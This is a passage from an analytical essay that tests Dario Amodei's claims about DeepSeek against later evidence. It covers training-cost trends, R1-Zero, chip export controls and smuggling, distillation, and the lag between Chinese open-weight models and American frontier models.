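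Amodei did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, though he did not do this calculation himself. V3 was exactly on trend if Sonnet cost that much, more expensive than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost less, and cheaper if Sonnet cost more. His figure of "a few $10M's" could mean $30 million or $50 million, so it doesn't settle which is true.

Amodei's 8x is also on the high side, because he used the top of the 3-4x range and counted the months up to his essay, although DeepSeek had finished training V3 by December. He put the gap between Sonnet and V3 at 7-10 months. At 4x a year, costs fall by 2.2-3.2x over that gap, and doubling this for V3's lower quality gives 4.5-6.3x. V3 is then on trend if Sonnet cost $25-35 million. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 would be slightly ahead of the trend by this estimate, but slightly behind it by Amodei's.

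The factor of 2 matters just as much. Amodei thought it was generous to DeepSeek, because Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, especially those of real-world coding. But DeepSeek's own evaluations put V3 roughly level with Sonnet and GPT-4o on standard benchmarks. If the models really were level, V3 was cheaper than the trend would predict as long as Sonnet cost more than $18 million to train. Amodei is probably right that V3 was behind, since developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, but he was judging a competitor partly on tests that only his company could see.

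### How fast do costs fall?

Amodei's figure of 4x a year was a guess. The older figure in his essay, 1.68x a year, comes from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the computing operations needed to train an image classifier to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen 44x, halving every 16 months. At that rate V3 should have been only about 3x cheaper than Sonnet, so its actual cost would be well below the trend. But Hernandez and Brown studied image models and counted operations rather than dollars. They also described a contest in which the dollar cost of training another image model fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, partly because entrants found cheaper hardware and used it better. Amodei was right to want a higher number for a comparison in dollars, though the 2020 results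 do not show how much higher.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Amodei's guess, which implies that costs halve every 6 months, with two published estimates of 8 and 7½ months. The two estimates measure different things, so they support his guess less than they first appear to. The 8-month figure, from the research group Epoch AI, is for the compute used in training. The 7½-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues studied the price of running models. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and attributed about 3x a year to better algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

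More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guessed that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) tracked the fall in the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. It fell 16x or 60x a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Scher settled on 20x, with a range of 2x to 200x.

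Scher measured how little compute followers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. This is easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. V3 was a follower, so Scher's rate is arguably the right one for judging its cost. But the method is fragile. One critic noted that the results for different levels ranged from 1.2x a year to more than 19,000x when Scher kept only the models with the most reliable compute figures. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a median of about 10x from a similar exercise and considered it unreliable. Scher's data also include DeepSeek's own models, so they are a poor independent standard for judging DeepSeek.

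Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5x a year, with a range of roughly 1.5x to 7.5x. Most of the weight went to an estimate for the compute needed to run models. The table repeats the calculation for each rate, keeping the gap of 7-10 months and Amodei's factor of 2.

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | How much cheaper V3 should be than Sonnet | Sonnet cost that puts V3 on trend |
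|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | Hernandez and Brown | 2.7-3.1x | $15-17 million |
| 2.5x | Tadepalli | 3.4-4.3x | $19-24 million |
| 3x | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.8-5.0x | $21-28 million |
| 4x | Amodei | 4.5-6.3x | $25-35 million |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 7.7-14x | $43-76 million |
| 20x | Scher | 11-24x | $64-135 million |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted at the three slowest rates of cost decline, on trend at Amodei's rate, and more expensive than predicted at the two fastest. Nobody outside Anthropic can say more than that. But the table does rule out the story that alarmed investors, that V3 had changed the economics of AI. Even under the assumptions most favorable to DeepSeek, that Sonnet cost $50 million and costs fall only 1.68x a year, V3 was about three times cheaper than expected. That would be an excellent result, but well within the range of compute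 multipliers that Amodei says labs find from time to time.

There may be no single trend to compare V3 with. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and found that most had saved less than half the compute. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale), and both save more as models get bigger. The first was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the second was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The experiments were tiny, so applying the results to full-sized models requires a very large extrapolation. If the finding holds, the historical rate is a poor guide to V3 and Sonnet, because the field had made both changes well before either model existed.

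### R1, R1-Zero and the crossover point

R1 caused the market panic, but Amodei found it "much less interesting" than V3. He thought it essentially replicated OpenAI's o1 and was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed. He was right about the cost. DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in Nature in September 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the paper's supplement gave the training cost as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s. At $2 an hour, $294,000 would buy 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 took. The cost also falls within the $0.1 million to $1 million range where Amodei had said a little more spending brought huge gains.

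His lack of interest is harder to defend because the essay never mentions R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released alongside R1. According to Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1*, DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's pretrained base, without giving it human examples of reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but did not constrain the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a small set of examples and added several more stages. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a commenter quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test, who considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". The commenter asked whether the big labs already knew this or Amodei was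 deliberately playing it down.

They may well have known, since OpenAI had kept o1's methods secret. By Amodei's standard of cost and engineering, V3 was the larger achievement. But R1-Zero showed every other lab that a strong pretrained model and automatically checkable problems were enough to train a reasoning model, without the slow work of collecting human reasoning. That affects how many companies could follow, which Amodei cared about. He also suspected that R1 drew so much attention because it was the first model to show users its reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had done so in December 2024, to much less excitement, so visible reasoning cannot fully explain the attention.

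Amodei expected the "crossover point" in reasoning models to pass "rapidly" as companies spent more on them. Spending did rise. Josh You (2026), in Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chinese companies could not match this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs Minimax and Zhipu combined.

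Companies behind the frontier kept up anyway. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes a diverse group of Chinese developers releasing open-weight models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds a repeating cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. On that account, the crossover point of January 2025 was the catching-up phase of one cycle, and Amodei mistook it for a brief opening that would not recur.

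The falling costs Amodei described are part of the explanation. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 20 months behind if costs fall 4x a year, but only 12 months behind at Ho's 10x, and distillation can shorten the gap further. The faster costs fall, the less unusual V3's low cost is and the harder it becomes for the leaders to stay well ahead. Amodei used falling costs to explain DeepSeek's success, but gave them too little weight when he predicted that fewer labs would be able to compete.

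### The threat to American profits

In Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely saw an awkward implication for Anthropic. Lovely noted that R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1. If DeepSeek's efficiency was on trend, American labs had presumably made similar gains without passing them on to customers, and had been earning high profit margins. A price war would then cut their revenue without cutting their costs. Researchers at leading American labs told Lovely that DeepSeek's results were within the improvement they expected.

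The inference goes further than Amodei's essay. He wrote about the cost of training V3, while R1's price depends mostly on the cost of running it, which the compressed cache greatly reduces. He also said that DeepSeek was the first to demonstrate the expected savings and that American companies would "soon follow suit", which suggests that they had not yet made all of them. But he did cite a price as evidence of the trend, noting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost customers about 10x less than the original GPT-4 had 15 months earlier. Prices can also fall because sellers accept thinner margins, so Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which carry little markup because anyone can host them. Competition pushed prices down, but by less than better algorithms did.

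Lovely's prediction has not held for Anthropic, which had recorded two profitable quarters by September 2026. But cheap models did take business. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive", and Mozilla's technology chief said that the alternatives could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model rises 3x to 18x a year, as models grow and reason at greater length. Enough customers have paid that price to keep Anthropic growing, which fits Amodei's argument about the value of extra intelligence.

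## Chip controls and the US-China gap since the essay

Amodei's other testable claim was that well-enforced controls could keep millions of chips out of China. The period since his essay is a poor test of this claim, because the US government loosened the controls, then sold exemptions from them, and did not tighten them again until November 2026.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, a restriction Amodei had wanted. The Commerce Department then announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In July Nvidia said that the US government would grant the H20 licences after all.

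A bigger concession followed Trump's October 2025 summit with Xi Jinping. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is a Hopper chip with the H100's computing power and more memory, so it is far better than the H20 for training. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export H200s and similar chips case by case.

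At Davos that month, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison depends on his forecast, because H200s are also used to run chatbots and recommend videos. Selling them resembles selling nuclear weapons only if large numbers of them will soon run AI that is just as dangerous.

Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped but did not say why or for how long. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers but Beijing was restricting imports to reduce China's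 dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. At $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 120,000 H200s, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the 600,000 as sales or one of the numbers is wrong. If the 600,000 figure is right, the Hong Kong stockpile was twelve times DeepSeek's reported holding of Hopper chips in January 2025. Amodei had treated China's chip supply as Washington's decision, but by late 2026 Beijing was keeping these chips out.

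According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department also used export controls against Anthropic, forcing it on 12 June 2026 to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

### Has China obtained millions of chips?

China has probably obtained more than a million AI chips if weaker ones count, since Nvidia had made more than a million H20s for China by January 2025. No reliable public total exists for chips as powerful as the H100. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), writes that the most important purpose of that week's congressional hearings was to find out how many had been diverted, and that Nvidia's chief executive "could not, or would not" say.

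Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

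Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. McGuire writes that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity three weeks after Washington extended its controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in October 2023, and that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days later. It had no customers and $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers could ship it the chips without a licence because on paper it was not Chinese. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it.

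Federal prosecutors have separately charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, as Anthropic noted in its 2028 paper. At $20,000 to $32,000 a chip, the range implied by Amodei's and SemiAnalysis's figures for DeepSeek, those servers would hold roughly 80,000 to 125,000 chips, more than DeepSeek was thought to own. Prosecutors found the alleged scheme, which fits Amodei's argument that large-scale smuggling is hard to hide, but only after the servers had gone.

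Documented smuggling and licensed H200 sales together come to a few hundred thousand powerful chips. That is well short of "millions", though the total excludes any smuggling investigators have missed.

Domestic production has added less to China's computing power than Huawei's prominence suggests. According to an analysis of the two companies' product plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale or buy the most advanced lithography machines. Anthropic chose this analysis to support its own case, and a share of Nvidia's output does little to show whether China has reached Amodei's absolute threshold. If Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 25 million H100s in a year, 4% would be one million. As chips improve, the ratio of the two countries' computing power matters more than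 whether either has passed a fixed number.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Amodei's argument that a million chips are hard to smuggle doesn't apply to this route, because the chips never enter China and their owner may have bought them legally. He didn't address it in the essay, although he had called for security conditions on foreign data centres in an op-ed three weeks earlier.

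Access to controlled chips outside China became important. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asia, which was possible because the law covered selling chips but not providing access to them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were reportedly doing this.

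In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that BIS (2026) said would stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. They also need one to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points on the government's scale of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a little over a third of the computing power on which DeepSeek trained V3.

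The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, so an operator might spread its Chinese customers over unconnected sites to stay under it. That would help companies running finished models more than those training new ones, because training a large model usually needs thousands of closely linked chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule is too new to have affected any model released so far.

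### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close to American ones partly by distilling American models through fraudulent accounts. It calls this industrial espionage and says it gives the labs near-frontier capability "at a fraction of the cost". It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said labs use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. But Anthropic also wants Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal, which suggests the law is less clear than the word "espionage" implies.

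If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 produced 2,000 tokens, the copied text would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Copying on this scale cannot replace pretraining, but it could help a great deal in the later stages of training, where a small number of good worked examples has a large effect. Anthropic also may not have detected all of the copying.

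Distillation also requires chips, and Anthropic itself says that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to do it effectively. SemiAnalysis describes frontier labs inventing methods that others then work out, which suggests that some of the catching up would happen without copied outputs. Distillation probably shortens the gap, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

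Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. This is a reasonable substitute for the most capable models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists nine key open-weight releases between January 2025 and July 2026, and eight of them are Chinese.

For each open model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days from when a closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Counting only on release days therefore understates the gap, and averages over time are more informative. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of many benchmarks. Mozilla's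 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, which means that the best closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models do.

Two other analyses show how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a single index and finds that the gap has shrunk since DeepSeek-V3. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are much further behind on the ones with private questions.

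| Source | Measure | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Same | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka | Same | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
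| Raschka | Same | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | After R1 | 4-6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | After R1 | 8-10 months |

The 9.8-month lag for V3 supports Amodei's claim that the model was 7 to 10 months behind the American frontier, which he made when most commentators thought it was level. But he expected the gap in chips to grow, and the gap in models has since narrowed on the indexes. The private benchmarks are the best evidence that the narrowing is partly an illusion, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

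American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so these figures understate their lead. Chinese labs are also keeping some of their best models closed, and the open-weight comparison overstates the American lead by leaving those out. A range of three to ten months is about as precise as the evidence allows.

### Failed controls or leaky ones

The gap of a few months makes the export controls look like a failure, since after four years of them Chinese labs release models that match what American customers were using in the same year. Anthropic thinks the gap is small because of leaks through smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and that closing them could produce the 12-to-24-month US lead it describes.

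The 2028 paper's numbers are at least consistent. It cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightens its restrictions. If the cost of a given capability falls 4x a year, as Amodei guessed, a lab with one-eleventh of the compute would be about 21 months behind. At the 10x a year that Epoch AI's Anson Ho guessed, it would be 12 or 13 months behind. At those rates, the measured lag of four months would correspond to a compute gap of only about 1.6x or 2.2x, respectively. Leaks are an obvious candidate to explain the difference, and so is the ordinary advantage of following a leader.

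The claim that the controls work but leak fits almost any result, because its supporters can take a growing gap as evidence that the controls work and a shrinking one as evidence that they need tightening. The November 2026 rule offers a fairer test, if Washington enforces it. If rented chips have kept the gap small, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If the gap is still four months at the end of that year, that would be strong evidence against Anthropic's explanation.

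Chinese executives support the claim that chips are a constraint. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who said that supplying controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. He has an obvious interest in being able to buy the chips, but it would be odd for him to say this about them if his company could easily do without them.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

The best argument against the controls is that they leave the Chinese market to Huawei. Chipmakers fund each new generation of chips with sales of the last, and their chips become more useful as more programmers write software for them. A Chinese lab that cannot buy from Nvidia has to make Huawei's chips work, so it helps fund and debug chips that Huawei may later sell to the rest of the world. Huang repeated this argument in the week of the hearings, warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a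 protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Earlier in the year he had called conceding China "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Brookings commentary of January 2025 made a related argument, that Chinese engineers learn efficiency from scarcity.

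Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls, and that Huawei is nevertheless losing ground to Nvidia. On efficiency, it argues that labs need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the lab with more chips should find more of these algorithms. Its paper also describes how chip sales to China could help Huawei, which could export its own chips if Chinese labs filled their data centres with American ones.

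The H200 case weakens Huang's argument further. Washington offered the chips, and Beijing limited the imports to protect its own industry. Selling more would not open a market the Chinese government wants closed. Defenders of Huang's view can answer that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. They may be right, but reversing the controls would not undo that. The cost to American firms is also modest for now. Chips and the memory they need are in short supply, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it doesn't sell to China.

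None of this rules out Huawei catching up within 10 to 15 years, and Amodei never claimed it wouldn't. If the controls help it catch up sooner, they do more harm than good unless the years before it catches up are unusually important.

### The forecast for 2026-2027

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. AI has already reached that level in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In software, according to Mozilla's report, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since surpassed, completed about half of tasks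 that take a person 12 hours.

"Almost all things" is a higher bar. ARC Prize reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on its ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70% with the standard setup. People can solve every environment in the test. Physical work has changed much less, and a drug discovered with AI still needs years of trials. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that such AI "may be close at hand" and that it expected transformative systems to arrive by 2028. With a year of Amodei's window left, his date looks a little early for the full claim, but far closer than readers who expected such AI in the 2040s would have guessed.

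Amodei also seems to have been right about the expense. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in one quarter of 2026 fits his prediction of "tens of billions", though part of that money went to serving customers.

His forecast that chips would decide who has such AI has held up less well. If an American lab builds it in 2027 and the present lag holds, a Chinese lab will have it three to ten months later, without China ever having openly bought millions of the best chips. The unipolar world would then last only months, unless self-improving AI or the new rule extends the American lead.

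A lead of a few months can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners before anyone else, and with its help Mozilla fixed more Firefox security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A four-month lead leaves time for that kind of repair, but not for the six months of safety work that Amodei, on ChinaTalk, had hoped a two-year lead would make possible.
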